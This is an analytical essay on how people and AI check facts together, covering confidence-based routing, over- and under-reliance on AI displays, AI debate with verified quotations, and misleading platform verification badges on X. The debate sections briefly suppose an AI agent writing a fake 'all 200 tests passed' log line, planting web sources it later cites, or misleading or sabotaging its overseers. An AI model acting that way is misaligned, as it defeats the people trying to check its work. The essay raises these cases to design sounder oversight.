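The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The team screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first wave, 475 of them rated the sentences without AI help, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The middle row of this table is calculated from the other two.

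| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The people were worse than the AI overall but better on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. Let *A* be the AI's overall accuracy, *s* the share of cases that go to people, and *h* and *a* the accuracy of the people and the AI on those cases. The combined accuracy is

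*A* + *s*(*h* − *a*)

Here *s* is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, so the result is 87.7% + 14.6% × (71.3% − 60.5%), or 89.3%. Routing adds 1.6 percentage points, and people check only about one sentence in seven.

The team picked the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so 1.6 points is probably a little too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

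### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

The AI does worse than the people on these 280 sentences, so it isn't obvious that it can help them. In a second wave, the team divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from the AI's output. Every display that included reasoning, verdicts or evidence carried a warning that the AI could be misleading.

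The table shows how often individual raters were right. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the group without help.

| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
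| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two displays) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing reports (debate) | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

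(The 71.3% in the first row is the accuracy of individual raters on sentences the AI got right. The majority vote in the first wave happened to have the same accuracy on all 280. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing each group with the unassisted group on the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were about 45% accurate on those sentences, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. Of the displays tested, this one also helped raters the most when the AI was right, and the gain and loss nearly cancelled out.

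Showing raters only the search results and evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI may have found a useful passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the passage can still reach the right one. This means the comparison doesn't measure only how much raters trust the AI.

This was the only display that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. The team compared nine displays with the baseline, and even if none had any effect, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one differed this much from it.

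In the debate display, raters saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Neither side could answer the other, unlike in the multi-turn debates that other researchers have tested. Raters neither over-relied on the AI nor benefited from it. They had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and the team suspects that many of them ignored it. The model also had no training in arguing both sides.

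The team offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus did not significantly raise accuracy on the 280 sentences, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed the AI when it was wrong.

### What changed with practice

To measure routing and evidence together, the team collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence. The raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With this figure, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 91.2%, while the team reports 91.3%.

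This is the study's best result, two points above routing to people without help, but the evidence may not account for the whole gain. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, and the assisted ratings came later from a pool that included earlier participants, so some of the assisted raters had more practice.

Practice can improve raters' accuracy. In a third wave, individual raters without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Routing the 280 sentences to them gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%. Showing them the evidence gave 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Practice alone may therefore explain about half of the earlier two-point gain.

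The fullest display, which showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The raters had improved while the AI had stayed the same, so following it was now more likely to lower their accuracy. A newsroom that tested a display on new staff could find a year later that the same display was making them less accurate.

### When people ignore a confident AI

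*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a second large experiment, which found the opposite problem. In it, 1,501 American adults judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, as about two-thirds were. Each participant saw the statement, a link to a Google search and an estimate from GPT-4o, such as "70% likely to be true." Participants earned money for accuracy and learned the right answer after each statement.

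The economists first calibrated the AI's numbers, so that about 70% of the statements marked 70% really were true. If the AI's probability is *x*, a person who simply follows it will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be how often people are actually right after seeing *x*. The best policy is then to give a case to people when

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and otherwise let the AI decide. This is routing by confidence again, but with a threshold based on how people respond to the AI's number. A careful reasoner who used all the available information would never do worse than the AI, so there would be no reason to automate anything.

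Real participants did worse than the AI when the AI's number, *x*, was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. At 50%, where the AI's number is no help, they were right 62% of the time.

In a second round, Agarwal and colleagues tested the policies that these results suggested:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI help | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
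| People who see one of only three possible probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's numbers helped people considerably when they had to judge every statement, but made almost no difference when the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people judged only the rest.

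Participants also put in less effort when the AI's rating was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it rated it 50% likely to be true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this only slightly reduced the quality of what people found out for themselves.

The larger problem was overconfidence. When participants called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The economists estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the reverse in professional radiologists, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. Professional fact-checkers might behave more like the radiologists, in which case training them to doubt themselves would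 be a mistake.

### How people can trust AI too much and too little

The two studies' findings can both be true, because the same person can make both mistakes. DeepMind raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict agreed with the AI about 15 points more often than raters working alone when it was right, and by about the same margin when it was wrong. They were more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at judging when they should.

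Whether that is too much trust depends on the cases. The AI was right on only about 60% of the 280 sentences, so agreeing with it more often did little to improve raters' accuracy. On the sentences it was confident about, it was right 92% of the time, and the same shift would add about 12 points to a rater's accuracy. A rater who still rejected a tenth of the AI's verdicts on those sentences would usually do better by accepting them all. Agarwal and colleagues found that people under-used AI predictions mainly when the AI was confident, while Jain and colleagues looked for over-reliance when it was not.

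The time people spent fits the same explanation. Seeing the AI's probability saved Agarwal and colleagues' participants only about a second per statement when it was between 25% and 75%, but seven seconds when it was above 75%. The DeepMind raters, who got the hard cases, spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help than without it, probably because they had more to read.

The displays also differed. An explanation is more persuasive than a bare number, and in the DeepMind study a verdict on its own caused no significant over-reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with the help of an AI's answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with incorrect ones from 78% to 83%. Adding links to sources instead of an explanation raised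 agreement with correct answers to 73% and lowered agreement with incorrect ones to 68%.

That supports the DeepMind finding about evidence, although most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. People may read more when the evidence is already on the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents beside each claim, one click away, and 64% of their 208 participants opened both for every claim. Participants accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and adding an explanation didn't significantly change either rate. Everyone had access to the evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment how they would have done without it.

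### Mistakes the AI is sure about

Sending only low-confidence sentences to people leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The DeepMind rater was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. The other 125 or so had confidence above 62%, so nobody would have checked them. Even perfect human checkers would have raised the combined accuracy only to 93.5%.

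The 50 runs use the same model and search tool, so they are not independent. A misleading page near the top of the search results can affect all of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. Checking whether the samples agree does not reveal these errors.

A model's answers to a repeated question can agree strongly and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students had asked GPT-4.1 the same graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller model's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate.

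Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On the science test that Ding used, when the smaller model gave two wrong answers to the same question, they matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, so it is still worth using, but the remaining errors are harder to find by sampling again.

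The models in those studies could not search the web. The DeepMind rater's confidence was fairly well calibrated on the material it was tested on, but it could be much less so on quotations. If every search for the joke about prepositions leads to the same quotation websites, all 50 runs may attribute it to Churchill. The AI's confidence would then be 100%, and no person would see the case.

Calibrating the confidence score on cases with known answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did, would help if those cases resemble the ones the AI will check later. It would show how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, though not which ones. A newsroom could also have people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts. In the DeepMind study, a 5% sample would have given people 82 more sentences to check and uncovered about six errors. Correcting those would barely change the overall accuracy, but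 the checks would give some warning if the AI's confidence stopped being reliable.

### What a stronger AI leaves for people

Models have improved a lot since the DeepMind team trained its rater. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the original AI. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but its benefit over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. On most of the statements it would send to people, Sol is only slightly less reliable than they are.

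The economists assumed, without running a new experiment, that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. This assumption is plausible if people see only a number, but less so if the model also gives arguments for it.

Errors in the database's labels make the remaining benefit of human help harder to judge. The economists reviewed 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the database, and in 12 the database's label was wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion held for all such disagreements, Sol's real error rate would be about 5%, not 14%. A 0.4-point advantage for human help is too small to trust when the database may contain that many mistakes.

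The DeepMind labels also came from people, and Jain and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI raters approach the ability of the experts who write the labels. They also argue that people will remain necessary, partly because an AI could sabotage the checking process and partly because people are by definition accurate about their own preferences. A commenter on an earlier post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues disputed the second reason, pointing out that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with themselves on reflection.

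### Testing the method on quotations

The DeepMind design would need several changes before it could show how well people and AI check quotations together. First, the answer key should come from recordings or original documents, not from a vote among raters.

A quotation test would also need different verdicts. Jain and colleagues told raters that a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. That rule works for facts about algae, but it could pass any invented remark that nobody has denied. Raters could also choose "unsupported," which the team counted as "inaccurate," so a genuine but obscure remark could fail. The team marked "can't confidently assess" as wrong, but a quotation test should give credit for a justified "not found."

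False quotations are rare in a careful publication, so testers who take quotations from one should report recall and precision instead of overall accuracy, and they would need a lot of material. They could add false quotations to save work, but they would then have to recalibrate the AI's confidence for normal use. They should also set the threshold on one batch of quotations and measure the results on another.

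The most interesting change would be to the evidence display. The DeepMind raters usually saw a couple of sentences from each source, which is enough to catch an altered quotation if those sentences include the original wording. But the same display could do harm when a quotation is taken out of context. A rater who sees the minister's words "We close the hospital" in a genuine transcript may become more confident in a misleading report, because the excerpt leaves out the sentences that would correct it.

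In one example from Warren and colleagues' experiment, a rater needs the full original passage to see what a meme left out. The meme said that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had invested in building it. The passage said this might be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

An experiment on checking quotations should compare at least four displays: no help, the matching passage, the same passage with the text around it, and the full passage with the AI's verdict. It should assign raters to the displays at random, run all the groups at the same time, and repeat the test once the raters have had practice. Some of the raters should be professional fact-checkers. The experiment should report results for wording and meaning separately, because a display that helps raters check one may make them worse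 at checking the other.

Routing could depend on the type of question as well as on confidence, with software comparing the wording and people judging the meaning. The testers could ask a group of readers what they think a quotation means. Those readers should answer before they see the transcript, because afterwards they can no longer read the quotation as the public would.

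## Using AI debate and quoted evidence to oversee stronger systems

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. They assumed that telling the truth is easier than defending a lie against a capable opponent. If so, the judge can often pick the right answer even if they couldn't work it out alone.

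The two opposing reports in the DeepMind study were a reduced form of debate, in which neither side could answer the other. In a full debate, each side reads and attacks the other's arguments, so if one debater leaves out an awkward fact, the other has a reason to mention it. The judge still needs to know whether that fact is real, and a quotation check can help.

### Judging a story without reading it

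In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave both debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The stories came from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used. The team chose hard questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The judge saw the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

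Each debate had three rounds, in which two copies of GPT-4-Turbo each wrote an argument of up to 150 words after reading everything from the earlier rounds. To make the debaters more persuasive, the team had the model write 16 versions of each argument and pick the one most likely to convince a judge.

The debaters could quote the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched the text and unverified if it didn't, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

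For comparison, the same judges worked with a single adviser, a set-up that researchers call consultancy. The team assigned the adviser an answer to argue for, which was the right one half the time. The adviser could write twice as much per round as a debater, so judges had the same amount to read under both methods.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
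| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. In debates where they did not question the debaters, judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, and the 60% baseline comes from a separate run with 24 other questions. The models are also nearly three years old. But the gap between debate and the single adviser also appeared in each of the team's earlier trials that compared the two, even though those trials used different prompts and word limits.

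### What a verified quotation guarantees

The mark guarantees that the quoted words appear verbatim in the story, but it doesn't show who is speaking, so a quoted lie from a character would still get the mark. It also doesn't show what the words mean in context or which passages the debater left out.

Even this limited guarantee helped. Khan and colleagues tried giving model judges only arguments, only quotations, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because a debater on the wrong side could lie more easily without quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater on the wrong side, but the team kept them because they are more natural for people to read. The team also warned that without the check, a debater could invent a different plot and the judge would have no way of noticing.

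A single adviser could still mislead with genuine quotations. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of these sessions, and in 74% of those cases they had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. The adviser often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. When questioning produced nothing, the judge couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

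Debate gives the opponent a reason to find the passage that a quotation leaves out. In the invented case of the health minister Dana Cole, one debater could quote "We close the hospital. There is no other choice," and the program would mark it as verified. The other debater could then quote her statement that the beam is sound. The judge would have both quotations, which the standard claim-checking procedure would not have provided.

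This only works if the opponent finds the right passage. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates. In 67% of those debates, the debater on the right side had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking one that clearly proved their case. In 26%, the answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 25%, the judge contributed to the error by misreading the debate or missing evidence.

Finding the passage may not end the argument either. In the *Panorama* case, the full speech was available, but people still disagreed about what it meant.

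### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject that many people have strong feelings about, unlike the plot of an old science-fiction story. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones.

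The judges assessed 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks. The right answers came from scientific journal articles. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser, and it had reference sources it could cite. Judges gave an initial verdict, had three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then gave a final verdict. The team collected 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a single adviser.

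| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The study's headline figures, a 15.2-point advantage for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after the single adviser. About half of the mainstream figure comes from the adviser making those judges less accurate. The difference for sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

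A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for climate change claims and reports that debate's advantage was 4% to 10% across the two topics. The COVID-19 figure was 10 points, so the climate advantage was presumably smaller.

Judges remained overconfident after both methods. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome (1 or 0). The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate.

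The comparison also depends on how often the adviser argues for the correct answer. By the study's counts, judges were right about 84% of the time when it did and 37% when it did not. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, consulting it would work as well as debate. People who consult an AI normally get the answer it rates most likely, and on many questions that answer is right more than 70% of the time.

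### A harder comparison

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that an oversight method should have to beat simply accepting the model's answer. They first reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which participants helped by a weak model outscored both the model and people working alone.

On the exam questions, participants did best when they sent the model no messages. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

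An invented example shows how much this strategy could explain. Suppose people know the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guess the other 57 from four options each. They will get about 57 right in total. The model gets 34 of the 43 right and 32 of the 57, for a total of 66. A person who answers the 43 and accepts the model's answers to the rest will get 75. These three totals match the scores in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, even though nobody in the example checked the model's work. If a stronger model knew all 43 answers too, the person could no longer improve on its score this way.

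The message counts don't prove that participants did this, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't fit the stories, which participants had no time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern there, and people using the model still scored ten points higher than the model alone. The result that holds up best in the reanalysis therefore comes from the stories, where participants could check quotations by asking for a passage and looking it up.

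The team then ran two experiments of its own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the smaller one, 192 people answered four questions each. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69%. Those who also read its arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's accuracy. Reading both arguments did help people when the model was wrong.

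The final version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), makes the larger experiment its main study. The 106 freelancers in it each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes per question researching online. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time." Half of them also saw GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer. That half got 73% right and the others got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer.

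Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." A quotation checker makes the opposite mistake by treating a quotation as false because a search didn't find it.

Supporters of debate can fairly answer that neither experiment tested it. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Their participants never saw two models answer each other over several rounds. The participants also had to find their own evidence, while Khan and colleagues' judges received passages that a program had already checked.

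An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a reasonable stand-in for a model that is trying to mislead. People need oversight most when they can't assume the model is honest, and a good record on ordinary questions would not help them if the model lied about the few that mattered.

However, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than having a leading model simply argue for its own answer. Their other 2026 paper, *FindTheFlaws*, points out that most studies count right verdicts but don't measure whether the judge found the real error. It includes arguments that reach the right verdict about a computer program but misidentify the mistake. A judge who accepts such arguments can score well on a test and then fail on harder problems. The paper also suggests that debate's advantage may shrink as problems get harder and debaters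 struggle to explain their reasoning.

The objection about the comparison seems right to me about experimental design, but it doesn't show that debate fails. A better experiment would compare full debate, with verified quotations, against an adviser that gives its own best answer, and would separately report the questions the adviser gets wrong. Someone who always accepts the adviser's answer scores zero on these, so results on those questions would show whether debate helps people catch mistakes.

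### When debaters become more persuasive

Judges in 2026 face models far more persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Khan and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because they show that persuasive skill can help a judge when a model faces a strong opponent. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate, because the adviser improved most at arguing for wrong answers.

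That result comes from debates about short stories in which a program checked the quotations. Training had also inclined the models towards honesty, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model trying to deceive the judge would concede less often. Persuading someone to donate also differs from these debates, because neither side has a correct answer to defend. The debater with the correct answer may not keep its advantage when both debaters are as persuasive as the best current systems.

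The test with quotations alone suggests having judges read the verified passages from both sides, with the surrounding text, and record a verdict before they see any arguments. If the arguments then changed many verdicts without adding evidence, the organisers would know that persuasion had caused the changes. Strict word limits would also help, because Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

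### Which other tasks have a check like this

Quotations suit debate because a program can easily check each one without relying on the model under oversight. A program can likewise rerun a calculation, test software or check a formal proof line by line. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in physics could rely on experimental data. In such cases, a judge can concentrate on the disputed step and leave the rest to the program.

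The check loses its value if the model can influence the record. Suppose an AI agent runs an experiment, writes the log and quotes the line "all 200 tests passed." The quotation matches the log, but the agent could have written that line without running any tests. The overseer needs a log from software that the agent cannot edit. Similarly, a model that can publish web pages could create the source it later cites.

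Errors that models share are harder to guard against. Khan and colleagues' debaters were copies of one model. If both copies associate the joke about prepositions with Churchill, the one arguing that he didn't say it may never look for the 1942 magazine. The freelancers' experiment shows a model failing to expose its own mistakes. GPT-4 had answered 12 of the questions wrongly, and experts judged only 39% of its suggestions for checking those answers likely to lead a non-expert to the right one. A debater from another company might do better, though models from different companies also share many errors.

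### Judging research without an answer key

Some decisions, such as which research to pursue, have no record to quote. Choosing research matters for oversight because AI companies want models to take over part of AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The revised judgments they were strongly confident in matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

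The final test uses only 92 pairs of proposals, in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with those choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the choices 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

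With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Some of the failures look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models changed their probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

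A higher score would still be hard to interpret, because the 77% measures agreement among people. No document can prove every expert wrong about a research proposal, as an old magazine can about a quotation. When a model disagrees with the researchers, its answer may be wrong or may reflect something they missed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

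Past decisions can partly substitute for an answer key. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked 11 leading models to judge research pitches in management, and the models barely beat chance. Training models on journals' publication decisions improved their judgment, but a model that learns from what editors accepted may also learn the editors' mistakes.

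Two models could debate which proposal deserves funding, and a program could verify every passage they quoted from the proposals and earlier papers. The judge would then know that the quotations were real, but would still have to decide which project was worth doing.

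## Verification labels and the incentives of platforms

A verification label is a mark, note or citation that shows readers that something has been checked. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates knew what the "verified" mark meant because the researchers had told them. Social media users usually get no such explanation, so they often have to guess what was checked.

### What a label can mean

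A label can support at least four different claims:

1. The account belongs to the person or organisation it names.
2. The file has not changed since somebody signed it.
3. The named person said these words.
4. What the person said is true.

Confirming who posted a video does not confirm that a quotation in it is accurate, and an accurately quoted claim may still be false. Suppose a defence minister posts a signed video from her own account and says in it, "As General Marsh told us, we have 40,000 reservists." The account's badge and the file's signature would both be correct even if Marsh had actually said 14,000. A fact-checker who confirmed that Marsh said 14,000 would still not know how many reservists there are.

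Readers confuse these claims, and they also misjudge what a platform has checked. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues surveyed people about the blue checkmark on Twitter, now X. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) quotes their finding that more than half of respondents thought the badge still required proof of identity. Xiao and colleagues also observed that account badges had come to signal an account's importance and the credibility of its posts. A reader can therefore go from believing that an account is really the minister's to believing that its posts are true, without noticing the steps in between.

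### The blue checkmark on X

Twitter introduced its verification badge in 2009 because impersonators were opening accounts in celebrities' names. Staff confirmed who was behind an account before granting the badge. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the badge to subscribers for about $8 a month.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, €45 million of the fine was for the checkmark. The rest was for X's advertising database and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The Commission did not publish its decision. Republicans on a US House committee released it in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

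The DSA does not require platforms to verify anyone, as the Polish regulator UKE noted in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). But it forbids designs that deceive users. The case therefore depended on the difference between what users would infer from the badge and what X had checked.

The new rules replaced the requirement that an account be "authentic" with a requirement that it be "non-deceptive," which allowed anonymous and fictitious accounts to get the badge. According to the European Commission, the badge now meant only that the holder had a phone number and a credit card and that X had not caught the account impersonating anyone.

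X said that people reviewed every application. The Commission compared the number of reviewers with the number of accounts reviewed and calculated that each review took no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average. The calculation assumes each reviewer worked 40 to 60 hours a week and only reviewed applications.

The badge looked almost the same as before. Clicking it on an account's page opened a box that read "This account is verified." For subscribers who had also shown an identity document, the box read "This account has been ID verified." An explanation of the new rules was three clicks from the feed.

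X warned in its risk assessment that some users might think it had verified a subscriber's identity and might let the account have "undue influence over their civic beliefs." Yet X told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the badge.

Subscribers also got more prominent replies. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) say that X should change how its algorithm treats the badge, and that explaining the badge more clearly would not be enough. In 2023, the French campaign finance authority told candidates not to use the paid boost in the six months before an election, because it amounted to undisclosed advertising.

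There is less evidence that users were harmed than that they were confused. Xiao and colleagues found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies more commonly gained badges after the change, which suggests that scammers were exploiting the misunderstanding but doesn't show how many people lost money. In one case, a customer seeking a refund from a travel company wrote to a fake account with a badge, which then tried to defraud them. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that the fee deters some spammers but is trivial for a government running an influence campaign.

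### X's reply and the appeal

X argued that users generally knew what the badge now meant, and it disputed the value of the survey. That objection has some force, because the survey dates from soon after the change and users may have learned the new meaning since. X also pointed to flaws in Twitter's old system and said some mistakes were inevitable. Both points are reasonable, but they do not explain why X kept the word "verified" for a much weaker check.

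On 16 February 2026, X, its parent xAI Holdings and Musk each filed an appeal at the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. Gript reports that X accused the Commission of "prosecutorial bias." The advocacy group ADF International is supporting the appeal and treats it as a free speech case in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026).

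*Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official EUR-Lex summary of the xAI appeal, lists eight grounds. Most concern procedure, the size of the fine, or whether the parent company is liable. In one that is central to the checkmark case, xAI argues that the Commission has stretched the DSA's protection of users' ability to make "free and informed decisions" to cover their general impression of the service. The Commission answers that users decide whether to trust an account, and the badge distorts that decision. The court's view could determine whether regulators can act against a misleading label without showing that it changed what users did.

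X had to pay the fine or provide a financial guarantee while it appealed, and it paid, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). It offered changes to the badge in March. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that by July X had replaced the word "verified" with "premium." Samyn and Rossetti complained later that month that X had changed the badge's meaning without changing its appearance. "Premium" is accurate, but users who see only the blue tick in their feed may still think it means the account is verified.

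In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a department official who accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its decision. The General Court had not yet ruled.

Meta also sells badges, but its paid scheme for creators on Facebook and Instagram requires government-issued photo identification. In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (September 2026) wrote that a free badge from Meta shows that platforms can offer verification without charging. But they consider the free badge scheme too weak and want the British regulator Ofcom to set objective standards.

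### How platforms label posts

An account badge does not show whether a quotation is real. To check quotations, platforms have used professional fact-checks, notes written by users and, more recently, answers from chatbots.

Professional fact-checkers publish their evidence, but they are slow and can cover only a small share of posts. Community Notes, X's alternative, lets users write notes under misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who were then at Twitter, published the method in 2022. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

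*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average level of ratings, *i*ᵤ measures how generous the user is, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. The last term, *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ, is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The program estimates all these values from the ratings alone. It looks for values that make its predictions close to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the published version, a note needed a score *i*ₙ of at least 0.40.

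Suppose *μ* is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +0.5 or −0.5. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful." This table compares a partisan note with one that appeals to both sides:

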